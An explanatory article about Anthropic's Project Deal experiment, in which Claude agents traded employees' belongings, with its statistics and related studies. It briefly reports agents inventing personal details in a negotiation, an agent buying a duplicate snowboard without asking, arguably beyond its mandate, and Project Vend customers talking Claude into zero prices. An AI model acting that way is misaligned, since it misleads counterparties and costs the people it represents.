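# Project Deal: Anthropic's experiment with AI agents trading for 69 employees

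## What Project Deal was and how it was run

Project Deal was an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its AI system, Claude, buy and sell personal belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. The trading lasted one week in December 2025. Each participant had their own Claude, which wrote advertisements, looked for buyers and sellers, haggled over prices and closed deals with other employees' Claudes. Afterwards, people brought in the goods and handed them over. Kevin Troy, Dylan Shields, Keir Bradwell and Peter McCrory wrote up the results in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, published on 24 April 2026.

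Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, it gave some people a weaker version of Claude than others, without the participants knowing. The stronger version got better prices, but a survey detected no difference in how fair people thought their deals were. News coverage such as The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* led with these two findings. A more controlled sequel with books, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), followed in September 2026.

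Economists have begun to theorise about an economy in which AI systems handle many or most transactions for people, and Anthropic wanted to see how near such a market is. It asked whether Claude could work out what people want and make deals they would be happy with, and whether more capable versions would do better. Recent economic research on bargaining between AI systems had mostly used imaginary goods or synthetic databases. Anthropic counts the real owners and real objects among the experiment's main contributions, and that seems right, because someone who will take a snowboard home has a reason to care what Claude pays for it.

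### Models, agents and an earlier shop

A *model* is a trained AI system that produces text. Project Deal used Claude Opus 4.5 (Opus), Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 (Haiku), its smallest. An *agent* is a model with a task and the means to act on it. Each agent in Project Deal was given one person's wishes and could post messages, make offers and close deals in Slack, the chat program that Anthropic's staff use at work. Many agents can run on the same model at once. If all 69 agents in a market run on Opus, they differ only in their instructions.

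Those instructions are in the *system prompt*, a text that the model receives at the start and that applies throughout. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a June 2025 report on an earlier experiment, includes part of one. According to that prompt, Claude owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Project Vend was a small shop in the San Francisco office, consisting of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Its customers were people, who messaged Claude on Slack, talked it into giving them discount codes and got some items free. They also started a craze for tungsten cubes, which Claude sold below cost. The shop lost money in its first month or so. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did better, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. Claude now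 had AI colleagues, including a "CEO" that sent it sales targets, but the customers were still human. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters twice persuaded Claude to cut every price to zero and left the business more than $1,000 in the red. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too accommodating for business. In Project Deal, the same kind of model acted for both buyers and sellers.

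### From the interview to the trading floor

Anthropic recruited volunteers from its San Francisco office, gave each a budget of $100, and promised that they would really exchange whatever their agents agreed to exchange. The volunteers had things to get rid of and, in Anthropic's words, "a possibly abnormal willingness to let AI play an influential role" in their lives. They were also colleagues who would see each other again at work. These facts limit how far the results apply to a market of strangers.

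Claude then interviewed each volunteer in a chat that took less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell, with an asking price and a minimum price for each item, and what they hoped to buy and would pay. It also asked how their agent should behave. One participant, Rowan, wanted his to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and to be really dramatic about it. Anthropic turned each person's answers into a system prompt for their agent.

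From then on, the participants had no say. The agents worked in Slack channels, where software cycled through them at random. On its turn, an agent could advertise an item, make an offer for someone else's, or close a deal. Because the software assigned turns, replying quickly presumably mattered little, although it matters a lot on a real classifieds site.

The bargaining had no set form either. The agents had to spot a possible match among hundreds of listings, propose a price, answer a counteroffer and recognise when they had reached agreement, all through chat messages in ordinary language. On an auction site, by contrast, the software determines what a bid is, how large the next one must be and when the bidding stops.

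No agent checked back with the employee it represented for approval, even in the middle of a bidding contest, so the agents were responsible for the results. A product that worked this way would be risky, and Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think anyone should deploy agents like this in the real world.

### How one bike changed hands

Anthropic published this negotiation over a folding bike from one of the markets where every agent ran on Opus.

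1. Rowan's agent posted a notice, in full cowboy voice, that it was looking for a bike of any kind. It gave its limit as $100 and offered to throw in some Halloween decorations or paintings as a trade.
2. The agent of a colleague, Celine, answered with a folding bike. It was about ten years old and needed some work, and the agent suggested something around $75 but was open to discussion.
3. Rowan's agent replied that $75 would be fair for a bike in good condition. It brought up the tyres and the latch, which needed attention, and proposed to "meet in the middle" at $55.
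4. Celine's agent suggested splitting the difference, at $65.
5. Rowan's agent took off its imaginary hat and accepted.

The final price of $65 is halfway between $75 and $55. Rowan's agent called $55 the "middle" in step 3, although it had made no earlier offer. That would be the midpoint only if the agent had first offered $35. The wording made an opening bid sound like a concession. Because the two sides then split the difference, each dollar's change in either side's first number would have moved the final price by fifty cents. If Rowan's agent had opened at $45 and they had still split the difference, the price would have been $60.

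Celine's agent also bargained gently. It could see the buyer's $100 limit but asked for only $75, then lowered its price by $10 after one round. Neither Celine nor Rowan approved any of these figures. In another run, where Celine's agent used Haiku, the same buyer got the same bike for $38.

### The survey, the disclosure and the gift card

After the trading ended, Anthropic compiled what each agent had bought and sold, and sent the participants a survey. The survey showed them their results from all four runs side by side and asked them to rank the four bundles from best to worst. They also rated individual deals for fairness and satisfaction. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and reached the ranking questions, and 52 finished it.

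Anthropic disclosed which of the four runs was the real one only after the survey, and people exchanged their goods after that. This order prevented people from favouring a bundle because they knew they would take it home. It also meant that they rated their deals before they could try the goods they were getting.

The exchange took place at a party. One participant, Mikaela, had let her agent buy itself one gift for under $5, and it offered $3 for a bag of nineteen ping-pong balls. This happened in the real run, so the seller brought the balls in, and Anthropic keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf.

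Payment came as a gift card. Its value followed a simple rule:

gift card = $100 + everything the person's agent sold − everything it bought

A participant whose agent sold a bike for $65 and bought a $12 item would get a card worth $100 + $65 − $12 = $153, and one whose agent made no trades would get $100. Participants kept any money their agents didn't spend, so each dollar haggled off a price stayed with the buyer at the seller's expense. Across the whole group, sales and purchases cancel out because each sale is another participant's purchase, so the cards should have cost Anthropic 69 × $100 = $6,900 however well the agents bargained.

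### Four copies of the same market

The four runs took place at the same time, each in its own Slack channel, with the same people, belongings and instructions.

| Run | Model behind each agent | Visible to staff on Slack | Goods really exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opus for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus or Haiku, with an even chance of each | Yes | No |
| C | Opus or Haiku, with an even chance of each | No | No |
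| D | Opus for everyone | No | No |

Staff could follow Runs A and B as they happened, but Anthropic did not tell them which run was real or how the two differed. Only the deals in Run A were carried out, and everyone in that run had the stronger model, so nobody lost money by having Haiku. Anthropic measured the disadvantage of having Haiku in Runs B and C.

Because participants in Runs B and C had an even chance of getting either model, those runs allow a conclusion about cause. If Anthropic had let people choose their model, the keenest traders, with the best things to sell, might well have picked Opus, and a higher income for Opus users would then have proved very little. Random assignment makes keen and indifferent traders equally likely to get either model, so a consistent difference in results, beyond what luck would produce, has to come from the model.

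In a market this small, chance could make any single run unusual. The software picks agents in random order, and a model given the same instructions twice will not write the same messages. Once a snowboard is sold, the seller can't take a better offer that comes later. Anthropic says it ran each kind of market twice because more data makes it less likely that a difference between the setups is due to chance.

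With two mixed runs, B and C, Anthropic can also compare how the same person, with the same belongings and wishes, does with Opus and with Haiku. If models are drawn separately for each run, each participant has a one in two chance of getting different models in B and C, so the comparison should be possible for about 34 or 35 of the 69 people.

### Fixed effects and p-values

Most of Anthropic's estimates depend on *fixed effects*, a statistical method for comparing people with themselves. In an invented example, Ana has many things that others want, and Ben has few. Ana's agent is Opus in Run B and closes 9 deals, then Haiku in Run C and closes 7. Ben's agent is Haiku in Run B and closes 1 deal, then Opus in Run C and closes 3.

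Looking at Run B alone, Opus seems to be worth 8 extra deals (9 against 1). Looking at Run C alone, Opus seems to do harm, with 3 deals against Haiku's 7. Both comparisons mostly measure the contents of Ana's cupboard. But Ana did 2 deals better with Opus than with Haiku, and so did Ben. A regression with fixed effects finds this by giving each person a baseline of their own:

deals = the person's baseline + *b* × (1 for Opus, 0 for Haiku) + chance

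Ana's baseline is 7, Ben's is 1, and *b*, the effect of the model, is 2. The baseline covers everything about a person that stays the same between runs, including how many things they listed, how attractive those things were and what they told their agent. A participant who had the same model in both runs doesn't help estimate *b* here, because their model didn't change.

The same method works for prices. Each item gets a baseline, so the sale of a lab-grown ruby is compared only with other sales of that ruby. Each run can have a baseline too, in case prices in one of the four were generally higher. Runs A and D contain no Haiku agents, but they are still useful for price estimates because they supply extra sales of the same items. Anthropic reports that this roughly halves the uncertainty about what each item normally sells for.

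Fixed effects remove only what is constant. If Opus agents found different trading partners than Haiku agents did, for instance, that difference stays in the data. Ten items from one seller are not independent evidence, because they share the same asking habits and system prompt. Anthropic therefore used *clustered standard errors*, which group results by person or by seller and widen the margin of error to match.

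A *p-value* measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. It is the probability, in that case, of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets nine heads. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences from a fair coin, 22 are at least that lopsided in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.02, and it is reasonable to suspect the coin. With seven heads, the count is 352 and the p-value is 0.34, so a fair coin would often give a result at least that lopsided.

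Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Anthropic follows this convention strictly, reporting an estimate with p = 0.057 as not significant. The threshold is arbitrary, and a p-value of 0.057 is almost the same evidence as one of 0.049.

High p-values are easier to misread, because they do not establish that an effect is absent. If a coin comes up heads 60% of the time, ten tosses will usually fail to reveal the bias, because the sample is too small to distinguish a slight bias from luck. Project Deal, with 69 traders and 61 survey respondents, could miss small effects for the same reason. When Anthropic finds "no statistically significant effect", the effect may be zero, or it may be modest and too small for an experiment this size to detect.

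### How much the agents traded

In Run A, the 69 agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000, or around $22 a deal. Counting both buyers and sellers, the average participant was party to between five and six deals. Most items did not sell, with roughly one deal for every three listings. That is still a lot of deals for a week in which the employees took no part in the trading after their interviews, but it is hard to call the rate good or bad because nobody has published a figure for what the same employees would have managed by haggling in person.

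The agents closed 782 deals across the four runs. Run A had slightly fewer than the other three, which averaged about 199 each. The mean price was $20.05, for a combined value of about $15,700, but only Run A's share of that changed hands. The median price was lower, at $12.00, because there were many cheap sales and a few expensive ones. Prices ranged widely, with ping-pong balls at $3 and a ruby at $65. At these prices, a couple of dollars is a sizeable part of a deal, and a seller who gets $14 for a $12 item earns about 17% more.

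## How well an agent represents a person after a short interview

The prices and deal counts show that the agents could find each other, haggle and agree, but not whether the people behind them wanted the results. In a market, an agent represents a person well when it makes the trades that person would make if they could see every offer and had time to think. That takes more than following what the person says in an interview, because nobody can list everything they want in ten minutes.

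An agent that closes many deals may still be a poor representative, because the number of deals and their prices don't show whether the person it represents gained from them. Economists judge a deal by the two sides' *reservation prices*, the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. Suppose someone would sell a lamp for as little as $10 and a colleague would pay up to $30 for it. A sale then creates $20 in *gains from trade*, and the price determines how they divide it. At $14, the seller gains $4 and the buyer gains $16. But if the buyer's agent has misread him and he would pay only $5 for the lamp, he loses $9 at the same price while the seller still gains $4, so together they are $5 worse off.

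A good representative also has to fill gaps in its instructions sensibly, which sometimes means not taking them literally. Rowan's agent advertised for a bike of any kind and added that it would even take a unicycle. If a colleague had offered one for $20, buying it would have fitted the notice, but Rowan might have ended up with a unicycle he couldn't ride.

People's satisfaction is better evidence, but it can overstate or understate how well an agent represented them. A man whose agent sells his jacket for $20 may be delighted if he never learns that someone else would have paid $50. A woman who wanted a kayak may be disappointed with her agent even though it searched hard and nobody was selling one.

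### A snowboard, some ping-pong balls and a dog

When the participants met to exchange their goods, one man found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic admits that a human probably wouldn't have bought the duplicate, but calls it "a bit uncanny" that Claude modeled his preferences so accurately.

After a chat of under ten minutes, one employee's agent picked out a snowboard of the same make and model as one he had liked enough to buy before. How uncanny this is depends on how many snowboards were for sale. If there was only one, the agent just had to guess that he would like a snowboard, and the matching make and model were luck.

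The agent misjudged how much the man would gain from another snowboard. Once people own one of something, they often don't want to buy another, however much they like it. The interview's questions about buying and selling would not naturally lead someone to mention a snowboard they owned and meant to keep. A more capable model might have thought to ask, but this agent was already running on Opus, like every other agent in the real run. One message to the man before the purchase would have prevented the mistake.

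*Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, a commentary from the legal technology press, describes the agents as acting on a general mandate, without approval for each deal, and says the snowboard purchase arguably exceeded that mandate. Whether it did depends on what the man had said. If he told Claude that he was looking for snowboarding gear, his agent stayed within its instructions and still bought him something he had no use for.

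Mikaela had told her agent that it could buy itself a present, so it was carrying out a wish of hers when it bought the ping-pong balls, even though her gift card was $3 smaller and she had nothing to take home. People often want to spend money on others, and an agent that always tried to get as much as possible for its owner would represent a generous person poorly. Without Mikaela's permission, the same purchase would have been a misuse of her money.

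It is harder to say whether Claude wanted ping-pong balls. The seller's agent had advertised them as "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility", and Mikaela's agent repeated that phrase when explaining why they were just the kind of weird thing it would like. A human buyer's purchase could be compared with their interview, but Claude had not stated its own tastes beforehand, so its choice may have reflected the advertisement more than any preference.

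Some participants wanted to arrange experiences. One employee's agent offered colleagues a free day with her dog, and another employee's agent expressed interest. The two agents' discussion was surprisingly long and included some invented personal details, but they eventually agreed on a date. Anthropic reports that the employees and the dog met as planned.

The afternoon with a dog involved no money, so a measure of success based on sales would miss it. The agents could arrange it because they negotiated in ordinary language. A form with boxes for an item and a price would have had no place for it.

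Both people also kept the appointment, which is better evidence than a favourable survey answer because it took some of their time. It isn't conclusive, because they were colleagues and either would have found it awkward to say that their agent had made a mistake.

### What Anthropic means by saying that it worked

Anthropic writes that "our experiment worked" and that AI agents can represent humans in a marketplace. Project Deal did demonstrate this in the sense that agents negotiated in people's place and reached agreements that those people then carried out. The claim that the agents acted on what people wanted rests mostly on what the participants said afterwards.

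Participants said they were broadly satisfied with how their agents had represented them, and on average they rated individual deals as about equally fair to both sides. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for an agent like this.

Anthropic describes the participants as very enthusiastic and says their willingness to pay was a surprise. About 46% said yes, which corresponds to 24 of the 52 people who finished the survey or 28 of the 61 who started it. In a group this small, chance could easily shift the result by ten percentage points either way. More than half did not say yes, even though the question, as Anthropic describes it, included no price and required no commitment. It is still notable that nearly half would consider paying, since private sellers can usually advertise used goods online for free.

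The agents saved people effort. The 69 interviews took under ten minutes each, or less than eleven and a half hours in total. That is under four minutes of human attention for each of the 186 deals in the real run, not counting the survey and the party. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that demand for AI agents in markets will depend partly on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort saved. An agent might therefore be worth having even if it bargains a little worse than its owner. Someone who would never have got round to advertising a lamp is better off if an agent sells it for $12, even if a patient human could have got $16.

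Anthropic can't say how well the agents traded compared with the employees they represented, because it ran no market in which people traded for themselves. It could have added one as a fifth channel, with the same belongings and the same week to trade in. The employees might have made fewer deals but chosen better things, or they might have been too busy to take part. Without that comparison, Anthropic can't rule out that some of the employees' satisfaction came from clearing out unwanted belongings and going to a party.

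Anthropic does not report the gains from trade, although it had part of the information needed to calculate them. Sellers had stated a minimum price for each item, so Anthropic could see how far above that minimum an item sold. Buyers gave their interviews before anything was advertised, so they could say what sort of thing they hoped to find and what they would pay, but they could not put a value on a particular ten-year-old folding bike. Anthropic could have asked each buyer after the exchange for the smallest sum they would accept to give the item back. It suggests only that such agents might "possibly" increase the gains from trade by reducing friction in the market.

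Participants ranked the bundles of purchases and sales from their four runs, but agents had put together all four bundles, so a person could rank one first and still have preferred to keep their belongings and the whole $100.

Another reason for caution is that the participants were answering colleagues' questions about their own company's product. Their answers may well have been sincere, but employees are likely to rate their company's product more favorably than the public would.

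The money also came from Anthropic, and people tend to be more relaxed about a windfall than about their wages. Turnover in the real run was about $58 per participant. Someone whose agent wasted $20 on a useless purchase would still have gone home with $80 they hadn't had before. Participants could end up poorer than they started only by selling belongings for much less than they were worth, which the minimum prices were meant to prevent. A bad agent would do more harm to someone spending their own money.

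### Project Swap and the limits of a five-minute chat

Anthropic tested representation more directly in Project Swap, which it published on 24 September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. Each chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, then sent an agent onto an open trading floor to pitch the book, haggle and strike deals with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to take home a summer read they would enjoy.

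Using books made the problem simpler because each person brought one object of the same general kind, and an agent mainly needed to know its owner's taste in reading. Anthropic also asked each participant to rank ten books by interest and could then compare this ranking with the agent's, so it didn't have to rely on how people felt about the outcome.

After a five-minute chat, the agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, where agreement means that both put the same book higher. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent matched the person on between 27 and 28 of them, about five more than the 22.5 that a random ranking would match on average.

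Another way to read the figure is to imagine an agent that knows the right answer for some pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. To score 61%, it would have to know 22% of the answers:

22% known + half of the remaining 78% = 22% + 39% = 61%

For any one person, a score like this is weak evidence that the agent has learned anything. A random ordering of ten books will match at least 28 of the 45 pairs roughly one time in five. Averages are more reliable, because lucky and unlucky orderings cancel out. If fifty agents ranked the books at random, their average score would almost always be between 45% and 55%. An average of 61% over a group of that size would mean that the agents had learned something about their owners. Even so, an agent choosing between two of the books for its owner would pick the wrong one about two times in five.

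Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it is when compared with a coin toss. A stricter test would compare it with the score of an agent that hadn't interviewed the person. Readers share many tastes, so an agent could beat 50% by ranking books by general popularity, for example by placing a popular novel above a textbook. Part of the eleven-point advantage could come from this kind of general knowledge rather than from anything the agent learned about the individual. A perfect score isn't a realistic target, because people who rank the same ten books again a month later will probably change some of their answers.

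The score also weights every pair equally. Mixing up someone's eighth and ninth choices lowers the score as much as mixing up their first and second, although a person who will take home only one book cares mainly about the top of the list. An agent that scores 61% might be good at finding favourites and bad at ordering the rest, or the other way round.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well. Where the market fell short, this was mainly because of what the agents didn't know about their participants, and less because of how they traded. An invented example shows how these causes differ. Dina has brought a thriller and Emil a history book. Dina would rate the history book 9 out of 10 and the thriller 5, while Emil would rate the history book 4 and the thriller 8. Their combined enjoyment is 9 + 8 = 17 if they swap and 5 + 4 = 9 if they don't.

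Their agents could miss the swap by trading poorly. Both might know what their owners like but overlook each other's notices, or hold out for a better offer until the market closes. They could also miss it because Dina spent her five minutes talking about a crime series she had once enjoyed, and her agent concluded that she would be happiest with a thriller. Her agent would then turn down Emil's offer reasonably, given what it believes. Either way, the two readers lose 8 points. Better bargaining would fix only the first kind of failure, and someone who watched the agents trade without knowing what Dina likes would not notice the second.

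Project Swap suggests that the duplicate snowboard was a conspicuous case of a common problem rather than a one-off among the 186 deals. Most such mistakes would be harder to spot, because a person who gets their fourth-favourite book has no reason to think that anything went wrong.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, which was possible because the agents needed nothing more from their owners after the chats. Anthropic found that an agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did. Project Deal had only four runs, so chance could affect its results much more than those of the re-runs.

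Missing information could be the market's main problem even though the model mattered so much to the negotiations, because an agent can negotiate well for the wrong book. A stronger model may get better terms from the other agents, but it can't account for the fact that the person it represents gave up crime novels last year unless she mentions it. It might do better if it also conducted the interview and asked more revealing questions. Changing the model only after the interview, when trading begins, doesn't test this.

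In Project Deal, missing information probably harmed buyers more than sellers. A seller's agent mostly needs to know which items to sell, the minimum price for each, and that more money is better, all of which is fairly easy to convey. A buyer's agent has to predict whether its owner would like objects the owner has never seen, at prices nobody has discussed. It had to do this among more than 500 listings of every kind, after an interview that also covered the person's own items, their prices and the agent's manner. That left less time for each subject than a five-minute interview about books alone.

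### Advice, coaching or full delegation

An experiment with a bargaining game gives some reason to hesitate about giving owners a say before a deal is final, though that seems natural when agents know so little about them. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting help from the same AI system. The researchers, from Harvard and Google DeepMind, recruited people through the online platform Prolific, and 243 of them completed the study in 81 groups of three.

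The players traded coloured chips. Each colour had a private value that differed from player to player, so a trade could leave both sides better off. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software chose one of them at random for the trade. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much they had increased the value of their chips.

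Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help, in random order. An Advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept or change. A Coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but couldn't stop it. All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On each turn of every game, players could choose to use the AI or ignore it and make their own move.

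Zhu and colleagues measured a group's success as a share of the largest total gain possible with its chips. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment with the same game, in which groups without AI help achieved 53.7% of the maximum.

| Kind of help | Players who would choose it again | Change in group score | p-value | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.006 | 0.888 | 1.00 |
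| Coach | 15% | +0.026 | 0.506 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. The Advisor was the most popular kind of help but hardly changed the results. The largest improvement came in games with a Delegate, which fewer than one in five people preferred. Many players gave control as the reason for their preference. One who liked the Advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

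The evidence for the Delegate is weaker than it looks. Zhu and colleagues made three comparisons with the groups that had no AI, which raises the odds of getting a low p-value by chance. They applied the usual correction, multiplying the smallest of the three p-values by three. This raises it from 0.033 to 0.10, which is no longer statistically significant. The abstract still says that groups "only significantly increase collective surplus under Delegate access". They also report a gain of 0.028 for individual players, but this is just the group gain of 0.084 divided by three, because a group's score is the sum of its three players' scores.

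The comparison groups are another weakness, because they came from a different experiment. The researchers checked that recruitment, pay and the game's interface were the same, but they didn't assign people at random to play with or without AI, so some of the difference could come from who was in each group.

Zhu and colleagues explain the Delegate's advantage by what they call a human filter. The AI tended to propose larger and more valuable trades than people did, and when people made the final decision, they often kept those trades from reaching the market. Players with an Advisor changed 29% of the offers they requested from it, making them smaller more often than larger. Players with a Coach changed their own offers only 30.5% of the time after hearing its comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time.

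This explanation fits some of the data better than the rest. Among accepted offers, those made with the AI's help created almost the same joint gain in Advisor games (3.20) as in Delegate games (3.29). The difference was larger for offers players wrote without help, which created 3.11 in Delegate games and 2.68 in Advisor games. People's edits to the AI's offers can't directly explain that larger difference, because the AI had no part in those offers. The researchers suggest that the Delegate's better proposals improved everyone's trading, but they concede that good bargainers may have been more inclined to write their own offers in Delegate games.

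Time pressure may also have put the Advisor and the Coach at a disadvantage. Players had sixty seconds to propose a trade, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond. Players with an Advisor or a Coach then had to read the response and decide what to do, whereas the Delegate acted without waiting for the player. Project Deal's market lasted a week, so owners could have taken hours to answer a message.

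But the most important difference from a real market is that the experimenters set the chips' values, so nobody had to work out what a player wanted. If a player altered a recommended trade and earned less as a result, the change was a mistake by the rules of the game. In Project Deal, an owner who overruled a purchase might have been supplying a fact that the agent lacked, such as that he already had that snowboard. Human intervention is likely to do harm when the agent knows exactly what the person wants and bargains better than they do, but it could easily help when the agent is wrong about two pairs of books in every five.

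People may also want things that a score doesn't measure. The human players favoured even swaps, one chip for one chip, although these limited what the group could gain. Zhu and colleagues argue that such offers also help to establish trust and show a willingness to return favours. Those benefits matter little among strangers using pseudonyms such as Bear and Bird, but more among colleagues, who might gladly give up a few dollars to avoid seeming greedy.

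The chip game also tested less complete delegation than Project Deal did. When a Delegate was available, players used it for about half of their offers and about a quarter of their responses, and 35% never let it make an offer. They could watch the game and take over on the next turn, which Anthropic's employees couldn't do. The employees also had no other arrangement to compare with full delegation, so the 46% who would pay for such an agent might have preferred one that asked them first.

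Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise called a veto window. The agent negotiates alone, then queues the agreed trade with its reasons, and the trade goes ahead unless the owner objects within a set time. They haven't tested it, and they warn that owners who feel obliged to check everything will lose much of the benefit of delegating. In a market like Project Deal, that burden would have been small, because participants with five or six deals each would have had about one message a day to check. Sellers would have had to wait a little longer to know whether an item was sold, and they could have missed another offer while waiting for a buyer who then backed out.

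A veto would have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard, but it would not have helped a person whose agent passed over something they would have loved, because owners would review only the deals their agents had decided to make. To catch those cases, the agent would have to ask its owner during the week about items it was unsure of.

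## How much a stronger model gained in price and in deals

In Runs B and C, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant Opus or Haiku, which let it measure how much the model affected the deals people got. People with Opus closed more deals, sold the same belongings for more and paid less for what they bought. The price differences averaged two or three dollars an item, and any gain on price came at the other side's expense.

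### Bargaining advantage

An agent has a bargaining advantage if it gets its owner a larger share of the gains from trade than another agent would with the same instructions. Suppose the owner of a guitar amplifier would accept $20 for it and a colleague would pay up to $40, so there is $20 in gains to divide. Two evenly matched agents might settle at $30, which gives each side $10. If the seller's agent is stronger and gets $33, the seller gains $13 and the buyer $7. The price is only 10% higher, but the seller's gain is 30% larger and the buyer's is 30% smaller.

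The two sides still gain $20 in total, so haggling better over a sale that would have happened anyway just moves money from one person to the other. A strong agent can also create $20 of gains by closing a sale that a weaker one would have missed, for example by overlooking the listing or holding out for $42. Prices and deal counts therefore need separate analysis.

### Two more deals per person

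Anthropic estimates that participants closed 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku (p = 0.001). The estimate uses person fixed effects to compare participants with themselves across Runs B and C. Adding a baseline for each run barely changes it, to 2.11. Judging by the estimate and its p-value, the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.9 and 3.3 deals.

The experiment's technical appendix lists 364 deals in the two mixed runs. Each deal has a buyer and a seller, so the average participant made 5.3 deals per run. A gap of 2.07 deals centered on that average means about 6.3 deals with Opus and 4.2 with Haiku, or about 50% more with Opus.

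Selling accounts for only part of this. Anthropic compared how often a seller's items sold with each model, using every item in both mixed runs (1,150 cases). An item was 6.63 percentage points more likely to sell when an Opus agent offered it (p = 0.057), which just misses the usual threshold for significance. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to one of 13 points.

The 1,150 cases are 575 items per run, or about eight per person, so an increase of 6.63 points would add roughly 0.55 sales per person. The remaining one and a half extra deals would then be purchases. The raw counts in the appendix also show a larger gap in purchases than in sales, though the difference is less pronounced. Opus agents made 208 sales and 219 purchases, while Haiku agents made 156 sales and 145 purchases.

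An extra sale almost certainly benefits the seller, who has already decided to get rid of the item and set a minimum price. An extra purchase uses up some of the owner's gift card, and benefits the owner only if the agent has judged their taste correctly. An agent that bought too eagerly would also close more deals. The 2.07 figure is therefore good evidence that Opus was better at reaching agreements, but weaker evidence that the people it represented were better off as a result.

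### Prices for the same item

The simplest price comparison uses 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, through an Opus agent in one and a Haiku agent in the other. The Opus price was $3.64 higher on average (p = 0.011). The p-value comes from a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with how much the differences vary from item to item. The reported figures imply that these differences had a standard deviation of about $9, so Haiku agents probably got the same price or a higher one for many of the items. The true average difference could plausibly be as low as $0.90 or as high as $6.40.

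In Anthropic's two published examples, the price gaps were about seven and eight times the average. Celine's folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, a gap of $27, and a lab-grown ruby sold for $65 and $35, a gap of $30. These examples show what can happen, but having Haiku usually cost sellers much less. If the ruby was one of the 44 items, it noticeably raised the average, since the average gap for the other 43 would be $3.03.

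The ruby still shows how a price gap can arise. The Opus agent asked for $60, and several interested agents bid the price up to $65. The Haiku agent asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Both agents worked from the same interview with the seller, but their opening prices differed by $20, two thirds of the final gap. The rest came from the bargaining. The Opus agent may have attracted competing buyers with a better advertisement, but it may also have been lucky, because the software gave agents their turns in random order.

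The 44-item test also ignores who was buying. A seller's agent might get a good price because it bargains well, or because it happened to face a weak buyer. Anthropic's main price estimate separates the two with a regression:

price = item's baseline + run's baseline + *s* × (1 if the seller has Opus, 0 if Haiku) + *b* × (1 if the buyer has Opus, 0 if Haiku) + chance

The two baselines are the fixed effects for items and runs. The number *s* is the change in price when the seller has Opus instead of Haiku, with the rest of the equation held fixed, and *b* is the corresponding change for the buyer. The last term covers whatever remains, such as who happened to get a turn first.

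Anthropic estimated *s* at +$2.68 (p = 0.030) and *b* at −$2.45 (p = 0.015), meaning that sellers got $2.68 more with Opus and buyers paid $2.45 less. The margins of error are again wide, from about $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and from $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers. The calculation included all 782 deals, but the estimates depend on the 161 items that sold at least twice. An item that sold only once can't help estimate *s* or *b*, because its baseline adjusts to fit its one price.

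The seller's gain is smaller here than in the 44-item test, which Anthropic attributes to the regression adjusting for the buyer's model. Opus agents sold to Haiku buyers more often than Haiku agents did, in 45% of their sales compared with 33%, according to the appendix's counts. At $2.45 per deal, this difference would be worth about 28 cents on the average sale, so it would explain some of the 96-cent gap between the two estimates if the 44 items had a similar mix of buyers. The two calculations also use different sets of deals.

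Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose which deals to close, and only closed deals have a price. Random assignment therefore doesn't fully rule out bias in these price estimates. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the regression may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising opportunities. Suppose one colleague would pay $40 for a lamp and another would pay $25. An Opus agent that seeks out the first colleague gets a higher price than a Haiku agent that sells to the second, even if both haggle equally well. The seller still earns more, so this affects our understanding of how Opus helped more than whether it helped.

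The error could also go the other way. If Opus agents sold items in a run where buyers showed little interest in them, they would have had to accept low prices for some. A Haiku agent in the same position might have sold nothing, and unsold items wouldn't count toward its average price. Haiku's average would then be misleadingly high.

### What a few dollars an item came to

The seller's gain of $2.68 is 13% of the mean price of $20.05, and the buyer's saving of $2.45 is 12%. Each is more than a fifth of the median price of $12.00. These averages don't apply to every cheap item, though. A buyer can hardly lose $2.45 on a $3 bag of ping-pong balls, so expensive items probably account for a disproportionately large share of the gap.

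In the real run, the average person made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. For someone trading that much in a mixed market, swapping Opus for Haiku would cost:

2.7 × $2.68 + 2.7 × $2.45 = $7.24 + $6.62 ≈ $14

That is 14% of the $100 budget, in a week when the person did almost nothing. The figure is rough because it combines two uncertain estimates and assumes that Haiku users traded as often as everyone else, when they actually closed fewer deals. Closing fewer deals meant they lost less through bad prices, but they also missed whatever the extra deals would have been worth to them. Nobody can calculate that value without knowing what buyers were willing to pay.

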